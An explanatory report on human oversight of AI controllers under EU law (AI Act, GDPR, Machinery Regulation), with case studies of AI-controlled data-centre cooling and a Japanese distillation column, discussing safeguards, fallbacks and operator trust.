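None of the five abilities requires a person to approve each action in advance. An operator who watches the valves and can intervene (a human on the loop) may be enough. Approving every valve movement would be as impractical across a city as in a heated office building. Software agents raise the same problem. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, expects their users to face thousands of approval requests and grant many by reflex.

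Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider may build the measures into the system, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both. For the water company, this could reasonably mean letting the system move most valves freely within pressure limits, but requiring human approval before it closes the main that feeds a hospital. The Act does not list which commands need approval, so the provider has to decide and defend its decision to the authorities.

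The preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, ensure that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override. For example, a minimum closing time for each valve would prevent pressure surges even if the operator is slow to react.

Lawmakers made reversibility a factor in deciding which uses of AI are high-risk, not which individual actions need approval. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list in Annex III, it must assess how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome, and whether a person can override the system. It may not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

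Article 14 does require prior human confirmation for *remote biometric identification*, in which software identifies people at a distance, typically without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Before the user of the system acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each verify it separately. For example, if cameras at a stadium match a visitor's face to a list of banned fans, a guard may not turn him away because of the match until two such people have verified it. The rule does not cover a door system that only checks whether an employee is who she claims to be.

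The word "separately" matters. Suppose each guard detects 80% of false matches. If the two judge independently, both will miss only 4% of them. If the second guard copies the first, they will miss 20%, the same as one guard alone. Even separate checks will not be fully independent if both guards look at the same blurred photograph.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so a second check may be most valuable in the cases where authorities are allowed to omit it.

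### The duties of the company that uses the system

The provider supplies the means of oversight, but the *deployer*, here the water company, has to staff the control room. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the company to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A night operator who must reach a manager by phone before stopping the valves arguably lacks that authority.

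The Act sets no staffing ratio or response time. Deployers may organise their own resources, so the company could put one operator in charge of the whole city if it could show that she was able to do the job. The company must also ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls that data, since even alert operators can do little if half the pressure sensors are out of order.

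The company must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the company has reason to believe the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. It must also tell employees and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

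The duty to suspend an AI system is hard to meet in a water network, because the city still needs water while the system is off. A company that has let its valve crews go cannot suspend the system safely, so to comply it needs enough staff to run the valves by hand.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A later copy of the law on artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*, gives the same new dates, which still stood in early October 2026.

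Many older systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. The high-risk rules will apply to a system for a use listed in Annex III that a provider puts on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private water company could therefore install a valve controller in November 2027 and run it for many years outside the rules. Many cases could depend on whether retraining the model counts as a significant change in design.

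### When an automated score becomes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

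Most valve commands, such as lowering the pressure in a district, fall outside Article 22 because they are not decisions about an individual, but cutting off one household is different. Suppose the company's software scores homes for suspected water theft, and a clerk then remotely shuts the valve at one of them. The company might argue that the decision was not solely automated because a person took the last step.

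The Court of Justice considered a similar argument in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a woman's credit score, and the lender then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

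The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the customer could demand an explanation from the lender, which did not know how the agency had computed the score. The rules on automated decisions would not have required the agency to give her that explanation, even though it had the information.

SCHUFA concerned two separate companies, and the Court did not decide when an employee's approval becomes a formality. Still, its reasoning should concern a company whose clerk shuts off nearly every household with a high score. The Court did not say what percentage of decisions must follow a score before a company "draws strongly" on it, and a percentage alone would be as ambiguous as a low override rate. Better evidence would be whether the clerk has information the software lacks, such as a letter about a broken meter, and enough time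 to read it.

The AI Act therefore concentrates on what an overseer can do, while the case law on Article 22 concerns how much weight the automated output had in practice. A company that gives its clerk a well-designed override button could still breach the GDPR if she never has a realistic chance to use it. The Omnibus did not amend the GDPR, but the Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in a separate package in November 2025.

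### Supervising machines that move on their own

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy. It has its own rules for autonomous mobile machines, such as a robot that drives through large water mains to look for cracks. Where relevant, these machines must have a *supervisory function* through which a person receives information remotely. It must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention. The supervisor must be able to stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position.

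The supervisor does not have to approve each movement or watch constantly. This suits machines that spend hours on routine work, but it makes the alerts critical. If the robot does not detect that it has jammed a valve, the supervisor may never look at the screen.

The Regulation also requires that the control system of a machine whose behaviour can evolve not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct the machine at all times. The rules on supervising mobile machines would not cover a valve in a fixed pipe, though other parts of the Regulation might apply to the equipment that drives the valve.

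To avoid overlaps between the two laws, the Omnibus will also stop most of the AI Act's high-risk rules from applying directly to AI under the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The Commission must instead write the technical requirements, including those of Article 14, into the Machinery Regulation. Until it does, manufacturers may rely on standards developed under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks.

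The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, which includes the AI Act's duty to assign a competent overseer. AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine would still have to be designed for human oversight, but the duty to assign an overseer would not apply. Employers would still have duties under other laws, such as those on workplace safety.

### Whether people can do what the law expects

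In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that most wrongly assume people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. The research he reviewed suggests that people often defer to bad advice, override good advice, and struggle to judge how reliable a prediction is.

Green also claims that such policies can do harm. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can point to the official who reviews its output, and the public may accept a system it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official. If Green is right, a weak oversight rule may be worse than none, because without it the agency would have to defend the algorithm rather than point to a reviewer.

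An experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports his first claim. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system discriminated, and another was programmed to be fair. The participants were equally likely to follow either version, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair version, although their own prejudices still had an effect.

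Discrimination is especially hard for an individual reviewer to detect because it may not be visible in any single case. Suppose a system recommends 60% of qualified men and 50% of equally qualified women. A statistician would need nearly 400 people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Even a conscientious reviewer who sees twenty files has almost no chance of detecting it. An audit of the system's combined results can find the pattern.

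The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about a water network, where a wrong command soon shows up as a change in pressure. The operator's difficulty there is lack of time. Suppose a valve takes three minutes to close, and an operator needs two minutes to notice a strange command and four more to work out that it is wrong. Her stop button meets the description in Article 14, but the valve has been shut for three minutes by the time she presses it.

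A defender of oversight rules can reply that the law could require oversight that has passed a test. Green himself proposes something similar. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

The AI Act offers some basis for requiring tests of the human overseer. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. Authorities could read the two together and expect tests to cover the overseer as well as the software. But neither article mentions testing the overseer, and a provider could argue that a good screen, a manual and a stop button are enough.

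For the valve controller, such a test would be fairly easy to run. The provider could plant wrong commands in a simulator and count how many the operators stopped before harm began. If they stopped few, more training might help a little, but making the valve close slowly, requiring approval for that command or forbidding it would probably help more.

This reply seems persuasive for errors that testers can simulate and operators can see. It is less convincing for unfair treatment spread over thousands of decisions, which even a well-trained reviewer lacks the information to detect. Green's objection is strongest there, and a company that relies on case-by-case review in such work should have to show that it also audits the overall results.

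## AI control of data-centre cooling

A wrong command to a cooling plant soon shows up in temperature readings, unlike a biased hiring recommendation. A data centre is a building full of servers, which turn nearly all their electricity into heat. In a common design, units near the servers blow air over coils carrying cold water. The warmed water flows to *chillers*, which are large refrigeration machines, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. In most plants, software with fixed rules decides how many machines to run, how hard to run them and how cold to make the water. At Google, an AI system first advised the plant's operators and later began controlling the cooling directly.

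### From advice to direct control

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, described the advisory system, which Google built with its AI subsidiary DeepMind. They trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.5 means cooling and other overheads add 50% to the computers' consumption. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system would not recommend settings that broke the plant's operating limits.

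Operators vetted each recommendation from the AI system and carried it out themselves. They told the developers that the system had taught them some better practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but that following its advice took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced the resulting system in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. It controls the cooling directly in several data centres while operators supervise.

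The operators had to judge the settings and enter them. Google could have kept the review and removed only the typing by giving them an "approve" button. But the new system makes a decision every five minutes, and under the expected-cost rule, such frequent review would be worthwhile only if operators often caught expensive mistakes. Direct control removed both the typing and the approval step, and operators now decide the limits within which the AI may act.

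### One control cycle

Each five-minute cycle has five steps:

1. Software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards combinations whose effects it cannot predict with confidence, along with any that would break safety limits set by the operators. It picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use.
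4. The data centre's local control system receives the chosen settings and checks them against its own limits.
5. If they pass, the local system carries them out, and the next snapshot reflects their effects.

The two checks in steps 3 and 4 are useful because they can fail separately. If an engineer mistypes a limit in the cloud software, the local system can still block the command. The checks are less useful against a fault that affects both. If both depend on a thermometer that reads two degrees too low, both could let an unsafe command through. This is one reason hazardous plants add safety systems independent of the controller.

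Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards but explain only some of them, so the purposes below are partly inference.

| Safeguard | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of the safety limits | Detects a breach that the predictions missed |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state after a breach | Protects the plant before anyone has time to react |
| Smooth transfer during the switch | Prevents sudden changes to the equipment |
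| Two-layer checking of actions | Blocks a command that breaks either set of limits |
| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | Reveals a lost connection |
| Uncertainty estimates | Keep the AI to actions it can predict with confidence |
| Conventional rules as a backup | Keep the plant running when AI control ends |
| Human override | Gives an operator's command priority over the AI's |

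Operators can leave AI mode at any time, which returns the plant to its conventional rules. Google also limited the AI to a narrower range of settings than it might have used. This reduced the savings, and Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao do not say how often any of the safeguards took effect, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

### What Google's savings figures compare

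Evans and Gao reported that the advisory system cut cooling energy by 40%. They measured this at one live data centre by switching the recommendations on and off, and published a graph of a typical test day. The saving amounted to 15% of the site's overhead, which also includes electrical losses and other non-cooling uses. The percentage saving in total energy is smaller still. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found an average PUE of 1.52 across the industry. At a site with that PUE, a 15% cut in overhead would reduce total energy use by about 5%. At an efficient site with a PUE of 1.12, the reduction would be less than 2%.

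The figure for direct control has a different baseline. Gamble and Gao compared the electricity needed for each unit of cooling with the same measure before AI control, and found an improvement of 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. They attribute the rise to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the period. That may be right, but repairs, new equipment and changes in the servers' workload can also affect a comparison with the past. Because the 40% and 30% figures compare different things, the drop does not mean that direct control worked less well than advice.

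Google staff produced both sets of figures. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the 40% claim because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

### Two buildings on alternate days

A later trial by DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building control systems, had a much better baseline. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, which tested an algorithm similar to Google's at two cooling plants that did not serve data centres. One cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

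*Reinforcement learning* is a method in which software learns from the results of its actions which actions earn the most reward. In this system, the reward was highest when energy use was lowest. The AI chose up to twelve settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps, and ordinary controllers then adjusted the equipment to reach them. Every five minutes, the AI sampled about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the effect on temperatures and other readings. The spread of their predictions served as a measure of uncertainty.

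The software kept a combination only if its predicted reading plus its uncertainty stayed within the limit. An invented example with a supply-water limit of 7.0 °C shows how this rule works.

| Combination | Predicted power | Predicted peak water temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 460 ± 5 kW | 6.5 ± 0.2 °C | Allowed |
| B | 430 ± 30 kW | 6.6 ± 0.2 °C | Allowed |
| C | 440 ± 5 kW | 6.6 ± 0.2 °C | Allowed and usually chosen |
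| D | 415 ± 5 kW | 6.8 ± 0.4 °C | Discarded, because 6.8 + 0.4 exceeds 7.0 |

The software usually adds the uncertainty to the predicted power as well, so C (445 kW) beats B (460 kW). In 5% of cycles it experiments by subtracting the uncertainty instead, which makes B (400 kW) the most promising, and then picks a combination at random, favouring the more promising ones. Wasting a little electricity for five minutes to learn whether B works is acceptable, but overheating is not, so the temperature check stays cautious even during experiments.

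For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's conventional rules ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It stayed within the limits on temperatures and other readings about as often as Trane's rules did.

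This is good evidence that the controls worked, although the developers and the supplier measured the results themselves. Trane had tuned its rules before the trial, so the AI might have saved more at a neglected plant. But it saved less in hot weather and under heavy loads, when the machines were near full capacity and it had few choices. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so the AI could save less over a full year in a hot climate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

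### What went wrong in live operation

Turning the building managers' knowledge into limits was difficult because they could judge whether a situation was acceptable but had never needed to write down every rule in advance. The final list had 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting readings. Some conflicted, and in certain cycles no combination of settings satisfied them all, so the AI had nothing to propose and control returned to Trane's rules. In other cases the limits blocked ordinary actions taken under Trane's rules, and the engineers had to relax them.

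The neural networks also learned to ignore the settings. These had nearly always been the same under Trane's rules, so the networks could predict energy use in past data quite accurately from the weather and the load alone, and they learned almost nothing about the effect of changing the settings. This fault did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores. The engineers exposed it with dozens of small tests, such as whether predicted energy use fell when one chiller replaced two at low load. To correct it, they cut the number of inputs and trained the networks only on data from days when the AI controlled the cooling, although they had about ten times as much data from Trane's rules.

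Sensors drifted, stuck at one value or jumped after recalibration. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but the team noticed some only after the AI had lost control of the plant. The AI could also compensate for a bad sensor. In one case, the supply water had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C). A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main one, so the AI set the chiller to 47 °F, and the water reached the building at 45 °F. An operator who saw only the 47 °F setting might reasonably have overridden a correct command. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same adjustment would have produced water at the wrong temperature.

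Finally, the engineers used fixed rules instead of the networks to set the number of chillers running. A chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, and the networks predicted only fifteen minutes ahead. The AI still chose the other settings.

Trane's rules ran the plant by default, and the AI gained control only when an operator flipped a switch. It lost control automatically if it broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or produced no action. Trane or the developers could also turn it off if they disliked its choices, and Trane then had to flip the switch again to bring it back. Taking control from the AI was therefore much easier than returning it, which is sensible when the conventional rules can run the plant indefinitely.

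### A production data centre in China

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 trial in two server rooms of a commercial data centre. The system learned from past operating data, without experimenting on the live plant or in a simulator, and then directly controlled the fans and water valves of the air-cooling units. The operator first let it control four of the eleven units in a room, then six, and finally all of them.

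Zhan and colleagues observed no breach of the temperature limits in more than 2,000 hours. They report energy savings of 14% to 21% over the standard controllers, which adjust each unit separately. Much of the saving probably comes from running the fans more slowly, because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. Slowing a fan by 10% cuts its power by about 27%.

These savings apply only to the air-cooling units, not to the chillers that supply their water. The AI tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which can shift a little of the energy use to the chillers. The units used only 4% to 6% as much energy as the servers, so the saving came to about 1% of the servers' energy use.

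The comparison is also weaker than one made on alternating days. The 21% figure comes from comparing the AI's performance on one day in November with the standard controllers' performance in May, at similar server loads. In a longer test, the AI ran four units for two weeks and the standard controllers ran them for the next two. The AI used less energy at every level of server load, so the saving was probably not due to timing alone. Four of the authors worked for Global Data Solutions, which supported the trial and helped fund the research.

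However, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that evidence from live deployments has not kept pace with new algorithms.

### Why cooling suits autonomy

Cooling plants respond slowly to most changes of setting. Suppose a loop holds 50 tonnes of water and absorbs 1,000 kW of heat from the servers. Even if the chillers stopped, the water would warm by only 1 °C every three and a half minutes. A slightly wrong temperature setting has a much smaller effect, so the software has several cycles to correct it, while ordinary controllers handle faster changes.

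This margin shrinks as servers become more powerful, because twice the heat warms the same water twice as fast. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 24% of operators had some racks that drew 30 kW or more, up from 19% a year earlier. When new racks arrive, operators may need to recheck limits and cycle times that were safe for the old equipment.

The results are also easy to measure, since meters record electricity use and thermometers show within minutes whether the water is too warm. Proving that the AI saves energy is harder, because nobody can observe how much the old rules would have used on the same day, but a company can alternate between the AI and the old rules, as Luo and colleagues did.

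Engineers can place hard limits on the AI's commands, for example by never allowing a chiller setting above 52 °F. The resulting water temperature also depends on the weather and the load, so the software can only predict it and engineers cannot guarantee it. The plant therefore needs monitoring and a fallback as well as limits.

Cooling has an unusually good fallback, since conventional rules ran the plant before the AI did. If operators block an AI command or switch the AI off, those rules keep the servers cool, and the only effect is a higher electricity bill. The fallback still needs maintenance, because rules that nobody has used or updated for five years may not suit the equipment. In the alternating trials, the plant ran on its fallback every second day, so operators would soon have noticed any fault in it.

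### Whether the operators trusted it

Nearly all of this evidence is about how well the controls performed, and little has been published about what the operators thought of them. Google's operators asked for the AI to control the cooling directly, which suggests that they were willing to rely on it, but they may just have been tired of entering settings. Gamble and Gao quote one operator, Dan Fuenffinger, who was impressed that the AI had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water. He said, "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does," although Trane's rules did improve when engineers tuned them.

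The AI's choices sometimes surprised the staff. In Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Gao said that the AI had suggested reducing the flow of water that carries heat away, when conventional thinking favoured increasing it. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) reports that operators at a site in the Midwest found the AI's new settings counterintuitive during a tornado watch, but closer scrutiny showed that the settings saved energy in those conditions. This suggests that the operators were still checking the AI's choices. However, saving energy may not be the first priority when a storm could cut the power.

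The trial in China is better evidence of reliance. The data centre's operator gave the AI more units to control as the results came in, and stood to lose something if that decision was wrong. But the company's permission doesn't show whether the night staff trusted the system or wanted to switch it off.

Donnellan and colleagues surveyed more than 800 data-centre owners and operators in April and May 2026 and found that they trusted AI most for lower-risk uses, such as analysing sensor data and predicting when machines need maintenance. They trusted AI much less to change equipment settings on its own, according to Techstrong IT (2026). The share who thought AI improves efficiency fell from 58% to 52% in a year, and the share who thought it reduces human error fell by 11 points to 40%. The survey covered attitudes across the industry, and many respondents may never have used a system like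 Google's.

A record of each time staff at a particular site switched the AI off, why, and for how long would show more clearly how much they rely on it. Neither Gamble and Gao nor Luo and colleagues published one. The reasons would matter as much as the count, because an operator who switches the AI off over a faulty sensor may trust it completely the next morning.

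## AI control in industrial plants

When the AI in a data centre's cooling plant fails, conventional rules can take over, usually with a larger electricity bill. A chemical plant, by contrast, may hold hot, flammable liquid under pressure, and some of its equipment may never have run well without a skilled operator. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives advice on using AI in such places. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published it in December 2025 with seven partner agencies, including the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

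The advice is voluntary and is meant for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers machine learning, AI agents and text-generating large language models (LLMs).

### Which AI the agencies place where

The agencies sort the uses of AI by the *Purdue Model*, a common way of arranging a plant's computers in layers, from the sensors and valves up to the office network.

| Level | What it contains | Example in a chemical plant | AI uses the agencies list |
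|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | A thermometer or a motorised valve | Supplies data for training models and detecting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | A small computer that holds one flow at its target | Small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one unit | The operators' screens and the control system behind them | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
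| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The archive of past readings | Models that predict maintenance needs or advise operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Orders, budgets and email | LLMs and agents that improve office work, and analysis of plant data for threats |

Predictive models usually work at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. This division is sensible because a bad command at level 1 moves a valve, which is more serious than a bad summary that wastes time in the office. Nearly all the examples for the lower levels are of AI that predicts, detects or advises, and only the entry for level 1 includes AI that acts on the process.

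CISA and ASD's ACSC also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and gives it no standing connection back in. An attacker who takes over the AI then can't reach the plant's valves. The design suits an AI that gives advice rather than one that controls the plant, because the AI can't reach the valves either.

### Safety decisions, alarms and lost skills

The agencies write that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their main reason is that an LLM can invent a plausible but false answer. They also note that engineers usually build some randomness into LLMs, so the same input may produce different outputs. This makes a safety function very hard to test, because an LLM that responds correctly in a test may respond differently to the same input later.

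For other AI, the agencies advise owners to limit how much it actively controls equipment without a human in the loop. If the AI only makes recommendations, these can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If it acts directly, a problem may escalate before operators notice. Where AI is updating the control logic, the agencies suggest bringing in a person when a reading crosses a safety threshold, when another sensor gives cause for doubt, or when the plant changes state. They call this human-in-the-loop decision-making, but the AI acts alone until one of these triggers occurs, so much of it is human-on-the-loop.

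The last of the guidance's four principles covers oversight and failure, and its premise is that people remain responsible for physical safety. Owners should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and log each component's inputs and outputs. The AI should have its own identity in the log, so an investigator can tell its commands from an operator's. Owners should also define safe operating bounds, test models in simulation before deployment, and attack the system to find its weaknesses. The agencies recommend tools that explain a model's decisions, but consider it an open question whether such tools are good enough for operational technology.

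An AI failure should not disrupt critical operations. Staff need a written procedure for bypassing or replacing the AI, and the plant's safety procedures must cover the new kinds of failure it brings. In the guidance, the agencies also tell owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, such as a minimum level of AI performance.

They also warn that false alarms distract operators and can cause needless shutdowns, and they advise comparing the rate of false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a fault is developing in one hour out of every thousand, and an AI that checks hourly detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy hours. In a thousand hours, it will raise about one real alarm and ten false ones, so an operator who learns to ignore its alarms will usually be right.

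Finally, staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The agencies recommend training people to check the AI's output against other sensors or what they can sense themselves, such as a pump's vibration. They don't say how often staff should practise running the plant by hand.

### The safety system outside the controller

Hazardous plants had safeguards against faulty control long before they had AI. A *safety instrumented system* is separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed limit, whatever the main controller does. It typically has its own pressure gauge, its own small computer with simple rules, and its own valve on the steam pipe. If the pressure rises too far, it closes that valve, and the main controller can't reopen it. Plants also use *interlocks*, which block an action unless certain conditions hold.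 For example, a pump won't start while its inlet is closed.

The safety system's rules are few and fixed, so engineers can test them thoroughly, which they cannot do with a learned controller. As with Google's two checks on cooling commands, the protection can fail if the safety system and the AI rely on the same faulty sensor.

The quality of the main controller still matters when a plant has a safety system. Suppose a conventional controller lets the pressure reach the limit once in ten years, and the safety system fails one time in a hundred when it is needed. Dangerous pressure then occurs about once in 1,000 years. If an AI controller lets the pressure reach the limit once a year, dangerous pressure occurs about once in 100 years, even though the safety system is unchanged. A plant owner who installs AI therefore needs to know how often it triggers the safety system.

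### When waiting for approval is dangerous

Singapore's advice to deny an action when nobody answers the request for approval works well for a payment, because the money stays where it is. But a running industrial process keeps changing while the request waits. Feed arrives, heat turns liquid into vapour, and the weather changes.

A *distillation column* is a tall vessel that separates a mixture by boiling it. Suppose the bottom of the column holds 10 cubic metres of liquid, and the target is half full. Cold rain makes more of the vapour condense, so liquid collects there at 3 cubic metres an hour. The AI proposes a new valve setting and waits for approval. While it waits, the level rises to five percentage points above target after ten minutes, and the bottom of the column is full after an hour and forty minutes. Rising liquid can block the vapour and ruin the separation. If the level were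 falling instead, a pump might run dry.

The AI's designer must therefore choose what happens while the AI waits for human review. Holding the valves steady is reasonable for a few minutes, but it becomes riskier the longer conditions keep changing. Handing over to conventional control is better if it can do the job. Handing over to an operator works if she is at her desk, knows the recent history and can still run the valves by hand.

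A full shutdown is the last resort. It may be the plant's safest state, but shutting down can require burning off material that other units keep sending, and restarting exposes equipment to unusual temperatures and pressures while staff do many steps by hand. *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), by a liaison council of three Japanese ministries, quotes a plant owner who expected "huge loss", including injuries, if defects in an AI interrupted operation. Another owner said his company could trust AI only with unimportant equipment, which might not need maintenance anyway.

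Shutting down the process at every doubtful reading could create more danger than it prevents. The safety system should stop the process when it reaches a real safety limit, and the AI needs a gentler fallback for anything less serious.

### The column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented case of a learned controller running part of a chemical plant is at a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, when it sold the business, now ENEOS Materials, to the ENEOS group. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, supplied the AI.

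Butadiene is hard to separate because the other substances in the mixture boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level, or product quality suffers. The column gets its heat from two sources: steam, which costs money, and waste heat from other processes, which is cheap but varies. Balancing these aims required adjusting two valves.

Conventional automation had failed at this. The plant's *distributed control system*, the network of controllers and screens that runs the equipment, mostly uses simple control loops with fixed rules, which struggle with several outside disturbances at once (Yokogawa, 2022). A more advanced method that predicts the process with a mathematical model had not worked either. Operators therefore set the two valves themselves, day and night, adjusting them often when rain or snow changed the temperature.

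### From simulator to valves

Yokogawa's AI uses reinforcement learning, like the cooling system in the Trane trials, but it learned on a simulator. Engineers built the simulator from the plant's design data, and the AI tried out valve movements on it. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, wrote in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the AI needed about 30 learning trials. Mistakes on the simulator did no harm, but the AI could learn only about disturbances that the simulator reproduced.

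The companies then compared the AI's choices with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and with live data. They checked whether its control was stable, whether the product would meet its specification, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

In the next stage, the AI advised operators. It could propose only values within the equipment's permitted safety range, and an operator judged from experience whether to use them, according to *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from the same council of ministries. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer story, adds that operators typed the AI's values into the control system themselves. This let them check the AI's decisions before any took effect.

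The ministries' summary includes a second project, by ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks, in which the AI's output goes straight to the plant. The project requires the AI to indicate when conditions are outside the range it was trained on. This is valuable in a controller because a model can produce a confident setting even for conditions unlike those in its training data. The summary lists no such requirement for the JSR column, perhaps because an operator still made every decision there.

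Direct control began on 17 January 2022. The AI set the valves through the existing control system, and the interlocks and other safety functions stayed in place. The companies had planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned. The test would count as a success if the AI ran the column for at least 30 days before a scheduled maintenance shutdown. It ran the column for 35 days. According to Yokogawa, operators only had to monitor it, and all the product was good enough to ship.

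### The operators' phone calls

One answer the production team gave Yokogawa was that they "had no worries at all", because the plant had safety equipment and they could stop the AI and return to normal operation. But someone on the team also recalled several calls to his mobile phone during the 35 days from operators asking if they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

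The calls are a good sign in that the operators were watching and were willing to doubt the AI, but they asked before acting. Yokogawa doesn't say whether they needed permission or only wanted reassurance, or whether anyone stopped the AI. If they needed permission, any override had to wait for the call, and in the invented column above, ten minutes on the phone would be enough for the level to leave its range.

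The team says that operators are now comfortable with the AI and that people can gain new know-how by watching it. This partly answers the worry about lost skills, although watching a good technique is different from practising it.

### What the reported results rest on

The AI resumed control after the maintenance shutdown and ran for nearly a year before the companies announced its formal adoption in March 2023. Yokogawa later described it in a customer story as a routine part of operations. The AI keeps the level within five percentage points of the target, and the team wants to narrow this to about two.

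Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that were a fifth of all the steam the column used, the total saving would be 8%. The companies have not published the amounts of steam, and they describe no trial that alternated the AI with manual control, so differences in weather or production could explain some of the change.

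They also report that the same AI model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown, and they take this as evidence that it is robust. According to the customer story, however, a new version with "even higher stability" began operating in April 2022, after Yokogawa had studied data on how the first one behaved. Both statements may be true if the new version differed only slightly, or if they refer to different changes. Even so, the record covers at least two versions, which makes it weaker evidence that a model can keep working without adjustment after the plant changes.

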